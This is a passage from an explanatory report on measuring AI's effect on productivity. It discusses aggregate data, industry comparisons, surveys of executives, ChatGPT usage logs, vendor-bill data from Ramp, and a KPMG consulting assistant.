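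The timing suggests that something other than AI started the acceleration in productivity. It began in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT was released, when investment in AI was still small. Americans had also been changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates, which could have raised productivity. AI may have taken over as the cause since then, but aggregate productivity data can't show when that happened.

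Comparing industries helps a little. Syverson found that productivity growth increased more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. It is more than twice as strong without retail, which uses little AI but improved greatly, though Syverson warns against simply dropping an inconvenient sector.

Some economists are more confident. Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, who noted that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth. The industry uses AI heavily, but it also sells AI and the computing power behind it. A boom in demand for those products could raise its output per worker even if its own staff gained nothing from using AI.

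*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by government economists Highfill and Samuels, compares the motives that early AI adopters gave in a 2019 survey with later changes in their industries' output, inputs and total factor productivity in official accounts. It finds some related changes, mainly greater use of research and development, but describes the overall link as "murky". It also finds that firms' predictions of their own AI use were at first too high, then too low, and recently about right, though use is much easier to predict than gains.

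A second paper by Highfill and Samuels, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), found that industries that used more AI charged lower prices, partly because they spent less on labour and materials. If AI caused the lower prices, revenue per worker would understate the gain, as it does when the furniture maker cuts its prices to sell more tables. But an industry-level correlation can't show that AI was the cause.

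National figures are more useful for ruling out very large claims. The finance executives expected AI to raise output per worker by 3.0% in 2026. If the whole economy had gained that much, other factors would have had to cut output per hour by almost 1% to leave growth of 2.1%. Even the 1.8% gain implied by their revenue and employment forecasts would leave only 0.3% for everything else, compared with 1.5% a year in the 2010s.

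This is a rough test. The *AI Survey Appendix* says that many of the survey's results are sample averages that aren't weighted to match the economy, but large and small firms expected almost the same gain, so weighting by size would make little difference. The J-curve is a more serious objection, because Syverson and his co-authors estimated that earlier technologies could depress measured productivity for more than a decade. On that view, the executives could still be right despite slow growth, but forecasters shouldn't add 3% to measured output.

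### Usage logs and vendor bills

Logs and bills can replace people's recollections of whether and when they used AI, but researchers still have to link this usage data to a record of output.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked company ChatGPT accounts to the finances of listed American firms up to March 2026. One part of the study covers more than 1,500 organizations and 17 million messages. The logs include use of a company account that a bookkeeper might overlook, such as a marketing assistant's. They don't include her use of a personal account or another provider's chatbot, and employees with a usage target can inflate the recorded use. The study also found that adopters tended to be larger and more valuable and to spend more on research, so comparing their productivity with that of other firms would introduce selection bias.

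Vendor bills are harder to inflate because someone has to pay them. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payments that 21,559 American firms made through Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills. It counts a firm as an AI adopter once the firm has spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months, which excludes an employee's brief experiment. It estimates each firm's headcount from online professional profiles.

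In the two years after adopting AI, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee increased headcount by about 10% relative to similar spenders that had not yet adopted it. Headcount at the other adopters did not change detectably. Comparing early adopters with later ones is better than comparing them with firms that never buy AI, because both groups eventually choose it. But this doesn't help if the timing of adoption depends on something that also affects headcount, such as new funding that pays for both AI and staff.

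The result is also about jobs, not productivity. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, whose customers are probably younger and keener on technology than most firms, so an ordinary insurer may not see the same growth. In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had no comparable growth in hours.

Bills are an imperfect measure of AI use. They leave out free tools and may leave out AI bundled with other software, and they rise when a vendor raises its prices or an employee sets agents to work on pointless tasks. Spending and reported gains can also correlate simply because executives who believe in AI spend more on it and report larger gains.

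Records of finished work can avoid that problem. Castellacci describes an AI assistant at the accounting and consulting firm KPMG that draws on the firm's records of moving clients to new business software. Consultants reported it saved them around ninety minutes a day, or almost a fifth of an eight-hour day. If they put that time into more work of the same kind, a project that used to take 1,000 hours should now take a little over 800. Time sheets might not show this, because consultants who bill by the hour have a reason to bill a full day. Completed projects per paid hour would be a better test, if the firm compared projects of similar difficulty and some teams had started using the assistant later than others.
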